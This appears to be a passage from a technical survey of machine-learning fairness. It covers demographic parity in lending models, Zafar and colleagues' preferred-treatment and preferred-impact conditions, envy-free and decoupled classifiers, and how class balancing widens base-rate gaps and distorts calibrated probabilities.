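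The outcome also depends on group size. If B made up only a fifth of applicants, parity would mean approving 46% of each group, and B's average score would fall by about 7 points. Liu and colleagues prove that, in general, the smaller the disadvantaged group, the closer parity brings its approval rate to the one the bank would choose for the majority.

One simulation used 301,536 credit scores from 2003, on a scale from 300 to 850, to compare Black and white borrowers. When the bank lost four times as much on a default as it earned on a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers, but maximizing profit or equalizing true positive rates did not. When the bank lost ten times as much as it earned, it lent so cautiously that even parity did not lower their average score.

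The scores and repayment rates are real, but the changes of 75 and 150 points are assumptions, and the model covers only one round of lending. Liu and colleagues show that parity and equal true positive rates can each do harm where the other helps, so neither is always the safer choice. They also show that parity is more likely to help if the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group's scores, since the bank would otherwise approve too few of its members. If a bank can predict how loans affect borrowers, they suggest the more direct policy of raising the disadvantaged group's average score as far as possible within a fixed limit on lost profit.

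### The case for equal selection

One argument for parity is that a benefit can matter more to some people than to others, whatever a classifier predicts about them. *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization* (2024) compares parity with social welfare formulas that give extra weight to people who are worse off. Under proportional fairness, a widely used formula of this kind, the protected group is typically selected at a significantly higher rate than everyone else, whereas parity requires only equal rates.

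Parity also avoids relying on doubtful records. *State of the Art in Fair ML* (2018) points out that recorded outcomes are often noisy and sometimes reflect the personal beliefs of whoever recorded them. For instance, an employer's past ratings of its staff may be a poor guide to who deserves a job.

*A Framework for Fairer Machine Learning in Organizations* (2020) objects that achieving parity between groups can mean passing over qualified individuals. And if an employer fills a quota with people who are likely to struggle, their results may seem to confirm a prejudice against the whole group. The paper accepts parity as a long-term goal, but argues against enforcing it strictly until the groups' qualifications are similar.

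Defenders of parity can reply that equal selection may itself make groups' qualifications similar. In the model of *Dynamic fairness* (2019), selection raises a group's future scores, and permanent parity leads both groups to the same average score and success rate. *From Fair Decision Making to Social Equality* (2018) finds that parity can make groups equally qualified and improve all of them, but it can also leave them equal at a lower level or prevent an equality that would have come about without it. In the lending simulation of *Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* (2025), gaps in credit scores persisted even under fair models.

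Group averages can also hide who benefits. In one setting of *Simulating Eutopia* (2026), another lending simulation, the choice of fairness constraint changed how many loans each group received, but roughly a quarter of one group and a fifth of the other never got a loan.

Valdrighi and colleagues used the same credit data as Liu and colleagues to ask when a fairer policy would also be better for the bank once borrowers returned with new scores. In their model, the bank loses five times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan. As in Liu and colleagues' model, repayment raises a score by 75 points and default lowers it by 150, but Valdrighi and colleagues also assumed that a refusal lowers it by 50. A loan then gives a borrower a higher expected score than a refusal whenever the chance of repayment is above 44%, instead of 67%. The assumed 50-point drop may be too favourable to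 lending, since Liu and colleagues note that a refusal has only a small effect on a real credit score compared with a default.

They first gave weight only to the worse-off group's approval rate. The cutoff for Black applicants fell from about 655 to 580, while the cutoff for white applicants stayed the same. The bank then did better in the next round than if it had ignored fairness. Approving applicants just below its break-even point cost the bank little, and those who repaid came back as safer customers. The bank's gain does not depend on how a refusal affects an applicant's score.

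When Valdrighi and colleagues aimed for equal approval rates instead, the cutoff for white applicants rose from about 600 to as much as 700. White applicants made up 88% of the data, and the business the bank lost among them outweighed its gains among Black applicants, so the bank now did best by ignoring parity.

A lender can gain later even if borrowers do not. In a further test, Valdrighi and colleagues assumed that a default lowers a borrower's score and that nothing raises it. Approving more Black applicants then reduced their average chance of repaying future loans. The lender's accuracy still improved, because many of those who had defaulted now had scores so low that refusing them was usually correct.

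## What if each group only had to prefer its own treatment?

A lender could then use a separate rule for each group and give the groups unequal benefits, as long as neither group would get more loans under the other's rule. In the loan example this doesn't help, because only identical cutoffs meet the condition. Separate rules of this kind improve accuracy only when applicants' features, and not just their base rates, differ between the groups.

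### Preferred treatment and preferred impact

Zafar and colleagues describe a classifier by its utility to the decision-maker and its benefit to each group. They measure utility as overall accuracy, and they assume that a group prefers whichever classifier gives it more benefit.

Suppose groups A and B each have their own rule. Preferred treatment requires that neither group would gain by switching:

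A's benefit under A's rule ≥ A's benefit under B's rule

B's benefit under B's rule ≥ B's benefit under A's rule

Preferred impact compares each group's benefit with what it would get from a classifier that satisfies statistical parity:

A's benefit ≥ A's benefit under parity

B's benefit ≥ B's benefit under parity

Preferred treatment and preferred impact each relax an older condition. If everyone faces the same rule, no group would gain by switching to another group's rule, so treatment parity implies preferred treatment. A classifier that satisfies statistical parity gives each group exactly the benefit it gets under parity, so statistical parity implies preferred impact. In theory, the most accurate classifier under either new condition is therefore at least as accurate as the most accurate one under the condition it replaces.

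Both ideas come from economics. A division of goods is envy-free if nobody would rather have someone else's share, and preferred treatment applies this test to whole groups. Preferred impact draws on the bargaining problem that John Nash set out in 1950, in which two parties try to divide something extra and fall back on a fixed allocation, the disagreement point, if they cannot agree. Here the disagreement point is the benefit each group would get under parity, so a decision-maker can depart from parity only in ways that leave neither group with less.

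### When different features predict for different groups

Zafar and colleagues illustrate the conditions with 300 men and 300 women, of whom 100 men and 200 women belong to the positive class. A positive decision is a benefit. One feature predicts the outcome well for women and a second feature predicts it well for men. The short version of Zafar and colleagues' paper gives the results:

| Rule | Accuracy | Men's benefit | Women's benefit |
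|---|---|---|---|
| Best single rule | 83% | 0% | 67% |
| Best single rule with parity | 72% | 22% | 22% |
| A separate rule for each group | 100% | 33% | 67% |

The best single rule uses the women's feature, classifies every woman correctly and denies every man the benefit. Adding parity helps some men but takes the benefit away from many women. The figures imply that with parity about 67 people of each sex receive the benefit, all of them qualified, while 133 qualified women and 33 qualified men do not.

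Separate rules make no mistakes. Neither sex would want to switch, since the other's rule uses the wrong feature and would approve fewer of them. Each sex has a higher approval rate than the 22% it gets under parity, so the separate rules satisfy preferred impact as well.

### What a base-rate gap does on its own

The men and women differ in their base rates and in which feature predicts their outcomes. In the loan example, the groups differ only in their base rates, because the screening signal works the same way in both.

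Under the most accurate rule, the cutoff is 1.00 for A and 1.42 for B. The lender approves 26.9% of B but would approve 36.3% under A's cutoff, so B prefers A's cutoff. A group always gets more loans from a lower cutoff, so each group accepts its own only if it is no higher than the other's. Both groups accept their cutoffs only when the two are equal.

The best common cutoff is 1.20, the same one a lender who ignored group membership would choose, so preferred treatment is no more accurate here than treatment parity. This cutoff is half a point less accurate than the most accurate rule.

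Rules more complicated than a cutoff do not help either. Suppose the lender subtracts a penalty of 0.11 points from overall accuracy for each point by which A's rule would raise B's approval rate. The best rule for each group, chosen separately, is then the same cutoff of 1.20. A pair of rules that leaves B without envy incurs no penalty, so it cannot be more accurate than this common cutoff. A similar calculation works for any base-rate gap and any group sizes, provided that repayers have the same distribution of features in both groups, and so do defaulters.

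A base-rate gap by itself gives preferred treatment no advantage over a single rule. This follows from Zafar and colleagues' definition, though they do not draw the conclusion themselves. It also holds if benefit means the share of repayers who get a loan, an alternative they mention, because a lower cutoff raises that share too.

The result changes when different features predict repayment in each group. Suppose the lender has two signals. The first works as before in A but averages 0 in B for both repayers and defaulters. The second works as before in B but averages 0 in A for both. The most accurate rule applies a cutoff of 1.00 to the first signal for A and a cutoff of 1.42 to the second signal for B. Switching to the other group's rule would cut the share of people who get loans from 50.0% to 7.7% in A and from 26.9% to 15.9% in B. Each group therefore prefers its own rule, and the lender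 keeps its full accuracy of 85.1%.

Different features do not guarantee this outcome. If the first signal averaged 2 for everyone in B, 84% of B would pass A's cutoff, and B would envy A more than before.

A lender could also remove envy without improving anyone's treatment. Suppose applicants in A and B live in different postcodes. The lender keeps the original cutoffs of 1.00 and 1.42 but also requires applicants under A's rule to live in one of A's postcodes. Nobody in B would now get a loan under A's rule, so B no longer envies A, even though every applicant gets the same decision as before. Whether each group prefers its own treatment therefore depends on how the lender writes its rules as well as on whom it approves.

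### Training such classifiers

Zafar and colleagues train rules that give each person a score, a weighted sum of the person's features, and make a favourable decision if the score is positive. Ideally, they would use the weights that give the most correct decisions while meeting the conditions on benefit. But those weights are very hard to find, because accuracy and benefit are both measured by counting people. As the weights gradually change, each count stays the same until someone's score crosses zero, and then the count jumps.

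They therefore replace both counts. The number of mistakes becomes a smooth measure of error, such as the one used in logistic regression, plus a penalty on large weights. The number of approvals becomes a sum of ramp functions, max(0, score), which are zero for everyone refused and equal to the score for everyone approved. For preferred treatment, each group must satisfy:

sum of max(0, score under own rule) ≥ sum of max(0, score under the other rule)

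For preferred impact, the right-hand side uses the scores from a parity classifier trained beforehand, so it is a fixed number. For preferred treatment, both sides change during training. Convex-concave programming solves these problems quickly, but Zafar and colleagues note that it may not find the best solution.

The ramp function is only a rough substitute for counting approvals. Three approved applicants with scores of 1 add up to 3, while one approved applicant with a score of 4 and two refused ones add up to 4, so a group could meet the condition while losing two of its three approvals. Doubling every weight also doubles the sum without changing anyone's decision. Zafar and colleagues checked actual benefits on separate validation data, where they accepted a shortfall of up to 10% of the required benefit or 3 percentage points, whichever was smaller.

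### What the experiments found

The first test used 20,000 invented people, half of them in the positive class, with two features related to both outcome and group. The second used 4,000 people whose classes no straight line could separate. In both tests, a positive decision counted as a benefit.

| Classifier | Accuracy, first dataset | Accuracy, second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Separate rules, no fairness condition | 87% | 96% |
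| Parity | 57% | 61% |
| Preferred treatment | 87% | 93% |
| Preferred impact | 76% | 84% |

On the first dataset, the unconstrained rules gave the benefit to 16% of one group and 85% of the other. The first group slightly preferred the second group's rule, which would have given the benefit to 20% of its members. Small changes to the rules removed this preference with almost no loss of accuracy. The new rules satisfied preferred treatment even though they gave the benefit to 20% of the first group and 84% of the second, a gap of 64 points.

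Parity was only 7 points more accurate than a coin toss. It equalized the groups' benefits by approving negatives in one group and refusing positives in the other. The preferred-impact classifier made only the first change, so it gave both groups more benefit than parity did and was 19 points more accurate. But it created envy in the opposite direction, because 86% of the better-off group received the benefit under its own rule and 96% would have under the other group's. A classifier that met both the preferred-treatment and preferred-impact conditions was about as accurate as one that met only preferred impact.

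Zafar and colleagues then trained logistic regression models on five random splits each of COMPAS, the Adult census data and a class-balanced version of the New York stop-and-frisk records. A positive decision is a benefit in all three datasets: a prediction that a defendant will not reoffend, that a person has a high income, or that a pedestrian has no illegal weapon and should not be stopped.

In every dataset, at least one group envied the other under the unconstrained rules. The preferred-treatment classifiers removed the envy and stayed about as accurate, but they did not satisfy preferred impact. The preferred-impact classifiers were more accurate than parity in all three datasets, with the largest gain on stop-and-frisk, but they did not always satisfy preferred treatment. Parity again greatly reduced accuracy and was close to random guessing on COMPAS.

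Classifiers trained to meet both conditions were more accurate than the parity classifier on COMPAS and stop-and-frisk but slightly less accurate on Adult. The conditions cannot have caused the lower accuracy on Adult, because the parity classifier used one rule for everyone and gave equal benefits, so it already satisfied both preferred treatment and preferred impact. The most accurate classifier that meets both conditions must therefore be at least as accurate as the parity classifier, but the training method failed to find it. Zafar and colleagues suspect that training each group's rule on that group's records alone left too little data. The ramp functions and the solver may also have contributed.

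The comparison with parity favours the new conditions more than it appears to, because the parity classifier could not use group membership. In the loan example, a parity classifier is only 60% accurate without group membership, but 82.4% accurate with separate cutoffs. Zafar and colleagues did not test parity with separate rules. They also did not test one shared rule without parity, which in the loan example comes within half a point of the best possible accuracy. Their results therefore do not show how much of the improvement came from using separate rules and how much from dropping equal benefit.

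### When a group prefers accuracy

Training a separate classifier for each group is called decoupling. In *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning*, Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues (2017) showed how to do this with any learning algorithm, using data from other groups to help when one group has too few records. They used decoupling to pursue parity between groups.

Ustun, Liu and Parkes (2019), in *Fairness without Harm*, combine decoupling with preferences but change what a group prefers. Their main concern is medicine, where a patient usually wants a correct diagnosis rather than a positive one. They require two things of each group's classifier:

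- Rationality: it is at least as accurate for the group as a pooled classifier that ignores group membership.
- Envy-freeness: it is at least as accurate for the group as any other group's classifier.

In one invented example, the same features predict opposite outcomes in two groups. Separate classifiers are wrong about a third of each group. A pooled classifier learns the pattern of the slightly larger group and is wrong about two-thirds of the other. If the pooled classifier were required to be equally accurate for both groups, it would have an error of 50% in each.

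In the loan example, the choice between accuracy and benefit decides whether B has a complaint:

| | Own cutoff | Other group's cutoff | Common cutoff of 1.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's accuracy | 84.1% | 82.0% | 83.6% |
| B's accuracy | 86.1% | 84.1% | 85.6% |
| A's loans | 50.0% | 39.8% | 45.1% |
| B's loans | 26.9% | 36.3% | 31.6% |

The most accurate rule satisfies both of Ustun and colleagues' conditions, although B would get more loans under either alternative. Of every 1,000 applicants in B, 94 would get a loan under A's cutoff but not under their own. About 57 of them would default and 37 would repay, so B's own cutoff is more accurate, but all 94 presumably wanted a loan.

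The other 906 applicants would receive the same decision either way and have no reason to prefer one rule. This qualifies Ustun and colleagues' claim that, under their conditions, most people in each group would choose their assigned classifier. Greater accuracy guarantees only that, among people for whom one classifier is right and the other wrong, more are better served by their assigned one.

A classifier may also look better for a group in the training data than it proves to be on new people. Ustun and colleagues prove that their conditions hold with high probability if each group has enough records:

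records needed ≥ (64 ln H + 4 ln(2k² ÷ δ)) ÷ ε²

H is the number of rules the learning algorithm can choose from, k is the number of groups, and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. The margin ε is the smallest amount by which the group's own classifier beats the alternatives in the training data. Halving the margin quadruples the number of records required. In the loan example, the common cutoff is only half a percentage point less accurate than each group's own. Even with two rules to choose from and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives more than 2.5 million applicants per group. Fewer may be enough in practice, since this number is sufficient but not necessary.

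Because small groups rarely have so many records, Ustun and colleagues do not always give each group its own classifier. Their procedure starts with a pooled classifier and repeatedly splits people by an attribute such as sex or age, each time choosing the split least likely to violate a group's preferences. It then tests the set of classifiers from each stage on records set aside earlier. It discards a set only if those records provide clear evidence that it violates a preference, so harm to a very small group can go unnoticed. From the remaining sets, it picks the one with the lowest error for the worst-served group.

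Ustun and colleagues tested the procedure on five datasets: Adult, two prediction tasks from COMPAS, and diagnoses of sleep apnea and lung cancer. The version that minimized mistakes directly, rather than through a smooth substitute, produced no statistically significant violations on new data. On the apnea data, it raised one group's accuracy by 31 points. Zafar and colleagues' method, trained separately for every combination of attributes, produced seven violations across the five datasets. Ustun and colleagues attribute such failures to the smooth substitutes, which can mislead when a group is small or contains unusual cases. But they counted violations by accuracy, while Zafar and colleagues designed their method to protect benefit.

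Two features of these experiments limit what they show about base rates. Ustun and colleagues corrected class imbalances within each group before training, which reduces or removes differences in base rates. Accuracy is also a doubtful measure of defendants' preferences in COMPAS, because a positive decision is a burden that even a future reoffender would rather avoid. Ustun and colleagues consider parity appropriate for sentencing and hiring.

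Each group can prefer its own classifier and still be unequal to the others, even in accuracy. On the apnea data, separate logistic regressions for all six groups caused no violations but widened the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups by 12.5 points. The result also depends on which groups the designer checks. When Ustun and colleagues used Zafar and colleagues' method to split the Adult data only by sex, they found envy among smaller groups defined by a combination of sex, immigration status and marital status.

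### Individuals who lose

A group can prefer a rule that some of its members would reject. In an example from Zafar (2019), *Discrimination in Algorithmic Decision Making*, 30% of men receive a benefit under the men's rule and only 10% would receive it under the women's, so men as a group prefer their own rule. But some of the men refused under the men's rule would have been approved under the women's, and they are worse off even though more men benefit overall.

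Economists usually apply envy-freeness to individuals. In *Envy-Free Classification* (2019), Balcan, Dick and colleagues bring that version to machine learning. They object to group conditions because such conditions can permit obvious unfairness to individuals. Their classifier may assign outcomes at random, and it is envy-free if no person would expect to be better off with another person's chances of each outcome.

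Requiring that no applicant prefer another's treatment does not suit loans. If everyone wants a loan, a person with a 40% chance of approval envies anyone with a 50% chance, so all applicants must have the same chance whether or not they would repay.

Individual envy-freeness is more useful when people want different things. In Balcan and colleagues' example of credit card advertisements, Bob may see a card with a higher interest rate than Alice's and not envy her if his card's rewards suit him better. A little randomness can also remove envy at little cost to the company. Suppose a company earns most by showing Ann an advertisement she values at 0 and Bob one that Ann would value at 0.1. If the company shows Ann her favourite, which she values at 1, one time in ten, her expected value is 0.1 and she no longer envies Bob. In a numerical example of this kind, every envy-free assignment without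 randomness costs the company at least ten times as much as the randomized one.

A classifier must also avoid envy among people it has never seen. Balcan and colleagues prove that if designers make only the training assignments envy-free and then extend them arbitrarily to new people, the number of training examples they need can grow exponentially with the number of features. A much smaller sample is enough if the classifier instead chooses at random among a few sufficiently simple rules.

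*The AR Fairness Metamodel* (2026) connects these ideas. It argues that individual fairness rules out envy among people in the same relevant category, and that group fairness, based on similar average utility, rules out envy among people who differ only in a protected attribute. The second claim requires more than equal averages over whole groups. Under parity in the loan example, an applicant with a signal of 1.2 gets a loan if she is in B but not if she is in A. Two such applicants can differ only in their group, and the one in A has reason to envy the one in B.

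### Which parity is the baseline?

Preferred impact protects each group's parity benefit, but a lender can achieve parity in several ways. The choice determines how much protection the condition gives:

| Parity baseline in the loan example | Benefit under parity | A's benefit, best preferred-impact rule | B's benefit, best preferred-impact rule | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everyone | 0% | 50.0% | 26.9% | 85.1% |
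| Lower A only | 26.9% | 50.0% | 26.9% | 85.1% |
| Move both groups | 38.1% | 50.0% | 38.1% | 83.8% |
| Raise B only | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 80.1% |

If the lender cannot use group membership, a restriction Zafar and colleagues placed on their own baseline, the most accurate way to reach parity is to refuse everyone. Preferred impact then protects nobody, and the lender can keep its most accurate rule. If the baseline instead reaches parity by raising B's acceptance rate, preferred impact reduces accuracy as much as parity does. A lender that chooses its own baseline can therefore decide in advance how much benefit it must give the worse-off group.

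The result for men and women also depends on the baseline. Parity gives the benefit to only 22% of each sex because it uses a single rule. With separate rules, the decision-maker could approve 50% of each sex and be right 83% of the time. Against that baseline, the perfect classifier fails preferred impact because only 33% of men receive the benefit.

When the baseline comes from moving both groups, the resulting rule also narrowly violates preferred treatment. The cutoffs are 1.00 for A and 0.93 for B, and 51.7% of A's members would get loans under B's cutoff, compared with 50.0% under their own. To satisfy both conditions, the lender must use 0.93 for everyone, which is right 83.7% of the time. Adding preferred treatment lowers accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and the lender no longer needs to know anyone's group once it has set the cutoff.

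### When the lender may not use group membership

Separate rules require the decision-maker to know each person's group and act on it. Zafar and colleagues acknowledge that anti-discrimination law often prohibits this. Zafar notes that in the United States such law covers credit, education, employment, housing, public accommodation and marketing. Dwork and colleagues limit their proposal to cases where using a sensitive attribute is ethical and legal, and Ustun and colleagues set a similar limit.

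Zafar's thesis describes preferred treatment and preferred impact as a departure from the legal perspective on discrimination, but the definition of discrimination it adopts could be used to defend them. The philosopher Andrew Altman defines discrimination as wrongfully putting people at a relative disadvantage because of their social group. Different treatment alone does not meet this definition. If no group would gain by switching to another group's rule, a lender can argue that its separate rules put no group at a disadvantage. The argument is less convincing when one group receives a benefit four times as often as the other, as in the first invented dataset, and it does not help where the law forbids using group membership at all.

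Sometimes the decision-maker does not have the group labels, for example because privacy law requires hospitals to remove them. In *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm*, Cai, Khalili and Zhang (2025) therefore learn the groups from the data. One network sorts people into groups by their other features, and a separate classifier makes the predictions for each group. They train the network and classifiers together so that each group's classifier is more accurate for its members than a pooled classifier or any other group's classifier. The network tended to put most people in one group, so they added a penalty for unequal group sizes.

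The experiments compared the method, which used two learned groups, with a pooled classifier and with separate classifiers for two recorded groups. A high-income label or a good credit rating is a benefit, a prediction of violent reoffending is a burden, and a prediction that a bank customer will open a term deposit is neither.

| Dataset | Recorded groups | Pooled classifier | Separate classifiers, recorded groups | Separate classifiers, learned groups |
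|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | Race | 81.3% | 80.7% | 83.4% |
| Violent reoffending | Race | 81.4% | 79.9% | 81.9% |
| German credit | Sex | 70.7% | 65.9% | 74.2% |
| Bank deposits | Age | 88.9% | 88.8% | 90.2% |

Splitting people by a recorded attribute lowered overall accuracy in all four datasets, most of all in the German credit data, which has only 1,000 records. Decoupling can therefore reduce accuracy when it leaves each classifier with too little training data.

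The learned groups did better, but much of the improvement on Adult did not depend on the new method. When Cai and colleagues grouped people with a standard clustering algorithm instead, they got 82.9% accuracy and more than three-quarters of their own method's gain over the pooled classifier. They also appear to have chosen their settings by results on the test data, which would overstate how well the method works on new people.

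The guarantee covers only the groups that the network creates. Black defendants could be worse off than under a pooled classifier without violating it, as long as each learned group did better as a whole. On the COMPAS re-arrest data, one learned group contained a disproportionate share of non-white men under 45, and the other a disproportionate share of non-white women aged 25 to 45. The combined rule formally satisfies treatment parity because it never uses recorded race or sex, but it still applies different classifiers to groups that partly correlate with race and sex, so the legal question remains.

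## What does balancing the classes across the whole dataset do to the gap?

Balancing the classes usually widens the base-rate gap, sometimes by a lot. One example is the data on 2012 New York police stops that Zafar and colleagues used to test preference-based fairness. Police stopped these people on suspicion of having a weapon. Having no weapon is the positive class, and a positive decision is a benefit.

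| People without a weapon | Black | White | Base-rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original records | 77,337 of 79,450 (97%) | 4,616 of 5,419 (85%) | 12 points |
| Class-balanced records | 2,756 of 4,869 (57%) | 160 of 963 (17%) | 40 points |

Zafar and colleagues balanced the dataset because a classifier trained on the original records predicted that nobody had a weapon and was right 97% of the time. They kept all 2,916 people who had a weapon and a random 2,916 of the 81,953 who did not. They report that an unconstrained classifier made similar predictions when they instead set a higher penalty for mistakes on the rarer class, but they chose balancing because it makes losses of accuracy easier to interpret.

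Balancing the classes also caused some of the accuracy loss under parity in Zafar and colleagues' experiment. In the original records, a classifier that clears everyone gives both groups the same benefit and is right 97% of the time, so parity can lower accuracy by at most 3.4 points. In the balanced records, clearing everyone is right only half the time. Balancing also widens the base-rate gap, which raises the lower bound on the two groups' combined error rates under parity from 12 points to 40. To reach parity, even a perfect predictor would have to misjudge at least 0.8% of people in the original records and 6.6% in the balanced ones.

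Their unconstrained classifier favoured Black people because, among the people whom police stopped, a larger share of white people than Black people had a weapon. They note that this is the opposite of what one would expect. The records include only people whom police chose to stop, so they don't show how often Black or white New Yorkers carried weapons.

### Why the gap grows

Keeping one in 28 of the people without a weapon divides the odds of having no weapon by 28 in both groups. For Black people the odds fall from 36.6 to 1.3, and for white people from 5.7 to 0.2. The ratio between the groups' odds hardly changes, from 6.4 before balancing to 6.5 after, and the difference comes from which records happened to be drawn.

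In general, if balancing multiplies the odds by k, a base rate p becomes:

new base rate = k × p ÷ (k × p + 1 − p)

The same odds ratio can produce a small or a large gap in percentage points. When both base rates are close to 0% or to 100%, there is little room between them. For an odds ratio R, the gap is widest when the two base rates are equally far from 50%, one above and one below:

widest gap = (√R − 1) ÷ (√R + 1)

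For the police stops, this is about 43 points. Balancing brings the overall base rate to 50%, which tends to bring the gap close to its widest. The table applies the same calculation to the other datasets, where a positive decision is again a benefit.

| Dataset | Odds ratio | Base rates before | Gap | Base rates after | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police stops, Black and white people | 6.4 | 97% and 85% | 12 points | 57% and 17% | 40 points |
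| Adult, men and women | 3.5 | 31% and 11% | 20 points | 58% and 28% | 30 points |
| Loan example, A and B | 2.3 | 50% and 30% | 20 points | 60% and 39% | 21 points |
| COMPAS, white and Black defendants | 1.7 | 61% and 48% | 13 points | 58% and 45% | 13 points |

Balancing the classes hardly changes the gap in COMPAS or the loan example, where the classes are already fairly even. It changes the gap most when nearly everyone belongs to the same class and the groups' odds differ widely.

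### Class weights lower one cutoff for everyone

Class weighting keeps every record but multiplies the training loss on positives by w₁ and the loss on negatives by w₀. Consider all the people who share the same features, and suppose a share η of them is positive. If a model gives them a probability q, its average weighted loss, using the loss function of logistic regression, is:

−w₁ × η × ln q − w₀ × (1 − η) × ln(1 − q)

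Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives the best value of q:

q ÷ (1 − q) = (w₁ ÷ w₀) × η ÷ (1 − η)

The weights add the same amount, ln(w₁ ÷ w₀), to everyone's log-odds. A classifier that selects people with q above 50% therefore selects those whose true probability η is above w₀ ÷ (w₀ + w₁), just as an unweighted classifier with that lower cutoff would.

Many software packages offer "balanced" weights, which give the two classes equal total weight. The cutoff then equals the overall base rate, so the classifier selects everyone whose chance of being positive is above average.

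In the loan example the overall base rate is 40%, so balanced weights lower the cutoff on the probability of repayment from 50% to 40%. Approvals rise from 50.0% to 54.9% in A and from 26.9% to 31.2% in B. The selection gap widens slightly, from 23.1 to 23.7 points, and accuracy falls from 85.1% to 84.7%. The weighted lender acts as if refusing a repayer were one and a half times as bad as lending to a defaulter. A bank that loses more on a default than it earns on a repaid loan would want a cutoff above 50%.

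Because the weights are the same in both groups, two applicants with the same chance of repaying still get the same decision. They could get different decisions only if the weights differed by group.

Duplicating positive records has the same effect on average as weighting them, as *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) notes. The derivation assumes that the model can learn the right probability for each combination of features, so a model that memorizes its training records may behave differently.

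### When the outcome is rare

Suppose a clinic offers follow-up care to people it predicts will develop a disease, so a positive decision is a benefit. Groups A and B are the same size, and 3% of A and 1% of B will fall ill. The clinic knows each person's group and has the same signal as the lender in the loan example, with future patients in place of repayers. Overall, 2% of people will fall ill, so balanced weights count each future patient 49 times as heavily as a person who will stay healthy. This lowers the cutoff on the probability of illness from 50% to 2%.

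| | A, no weights | A, balanced weights | B, no weights | B, balanced weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff on the signal | 2.74 | 0.79 | 3.30 | 1.35 |
| True positive rate (recall) | 23% | 89% | 10% | 74% |
| False positive rate | 0.3% | 21% | 0.05% | 9% |
| Selection rate (benefit) | 1.0% | 23.4% | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| Precision | 70% | 11% | 67% | 8% |
| Accuracy | 97% | 79% | 99% | 91% |
| Balanced accuracy | 61% | 84% | 55% | 83% |

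Without weights, the clinic misses most future patients. Of every 10,000 people in A, 300 will fall ill, but the clinic selects only 99 people and finds 69 of the future patients. With balanced weights, it selects 2,343 people and finds 266. In B, where 100 of every 10,000 will fall ill, it selects 15 people and finds 10 future patients without weights, and selects 948 and finds 74 with balanced weights.

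The selection gap grows from 0.8 to 14 points, but A's selection rate falls from 6.8 times B's to 2.5 times. An auditor who uses the difference between the rates would conclude that the weights made benefits less equal, while one who uses the ratio would conclude that they made benefits more equal.

The accuracy gap depends just as much on the measure. The difference in accuracy between the two groups was less than 2 points and is now 12, because the clinic raises many more false alarms in A. Balanced accuracy, which counts positives and negatives equally, is nearly the same in both groups. If a positive decision were a burden, such as a fraud investigation, innocent people in A would face it more than twice as often as innocent people in B.

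Balancing the classes widens the gap because it moves both cutoffs closer to most people's signals. The weights lower each cutoff by 1.95, so the two stay 0.56 apart. Before weighting, both cutoffs are far above most people's signals, so few people fall between them. After weighting, many do, and each of them would be selected in A but not in B.

If the clinic ignored group membership, balanced weights would give everyone a cutoff of 1.00. The clinic would then select 17.9% of A and 16.6% of B, a gap of 1.4 points. So in this example, most of the 14-point gap comes from using group membership together with the weights.

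### What balancing does to probabilities

Balanced weights also change what a score means. In the clinic example, a weighted score of 50% corresponds to a 2% chance of illness. A signal of 1 is equally common among future patients and healthy people. Someone with that signal has a 3% chance of illness in A and a 1% chance in B, but the weighted scores are 60% and 33%.

Such scores are not calibrated, but a given score still means the same chance of illness in both groups. They therefore satisfy the looser criterion that Chouldechova applied to COMPAS, and a single correction can repair them for both groups. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, gives the standard formula, which in odds is:

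corrected odds = score odds × population odds ÷ training odds

The population odds come from the overall base rate among the people the model will be used on, and the training odds come from the base rate in the balanced data. For the clinic, the correction divides the odds by 49. This correction is exact if balancing changed only the proportions of the two classes. Randomly discarding negatives meets this condition because the remaining negatives are still a random sample.

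In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) measured the damage from balancing in ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients. A positive prediction flags a patient as being at risk, which can bring needed care but also unnecessary alarm or treatment. They trained each model on the original records and on three balanced versions, then tested it on records with the original proportions. One version duplicated records from the rarer class, another discarded records from the more common class, and the third used SMOTE, a popular method that creates artificial records by interpolating between real ones.

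The models ranked patients about as well as before, or slightly worse. The area under the ROC curve, which is 1 for perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing, fell by 0.002 to 0.01 in the typical comparison. But the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities rose by 0.029 to 0.080.

Their results also provide a check on the derivation of the log-odds shift. They report a calibration intercept, which is zero if a model's risk estimates are correct on average and negative if they are too high. If balancing only shifts the log-odds, the intercept should be about −ln((1 − p) ÷ p), where p is the base rate.

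| Outcome and model | Base rate | Expected | Original records | Duplicating | Discarding | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary artery disease, logistic regression | 11.1% | −2.08 | 0.05 | −2.08 | −2.12 | −2.05 |
| High ketones, logistic regression | 21.6% | −1.29 | −0.09 | −1.32 | −1.38 | −1.27 |
| Diabetes in Pima women, logistic regression | 34.9% | −0.62 | 0.03 | −0.61 | −0.63 | −0.67 |
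| Undiagnosed diabetes, boosted trees | 4.0% | −3.18 | −0.20 | −3.27 | −3.42 | −1.81 |
| Death within 48 hours, boosted trees | 4.6% | −3.03 | −0.05 | −0.91 | −3.16 | −0.36 |

The match is close for these logistic regressions, whichever way the researchers balanced the data. (In another dataset, on cardiovascular deaths, the logistic regression already had an intercept of −3.30 before balancing, which barely changed it.) Boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, are more flexible. Discarding records shifted their probabilities by about the expected amount, but duplication and SMOTE sometimes shifted them much less. A flexible model can probably fit the added records closely without raising its predictions for other people by the full amount.

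Liu found a similar pattern in five public datasets, using two kinds of tree-based model. Liu sorted the predictions into ten bins by score and averaged the distance between the predicted and actual share of positives in each bin.

| Training | Average calibration error |
|---|---|
| Original records | 0.052 |
| Class weights | 0.058 |
| SMOTE | 0.061 |
| Duplicating positives | 0.064 |
| Discarding negatives | 0.186 |
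| SMOTE, then recalibration | 0.021–0.025 |

Liu concludes that class weights do little harm because they leave the data unaltered. That conclusion may not extend beyond models like the random forests in the experiment, whose trees grew with no limit on depth. A branch that ends in records of a single class gives the same prediction however heavily those records are weighted. But in a logistic regression, weights should do about as much harm as resampling.

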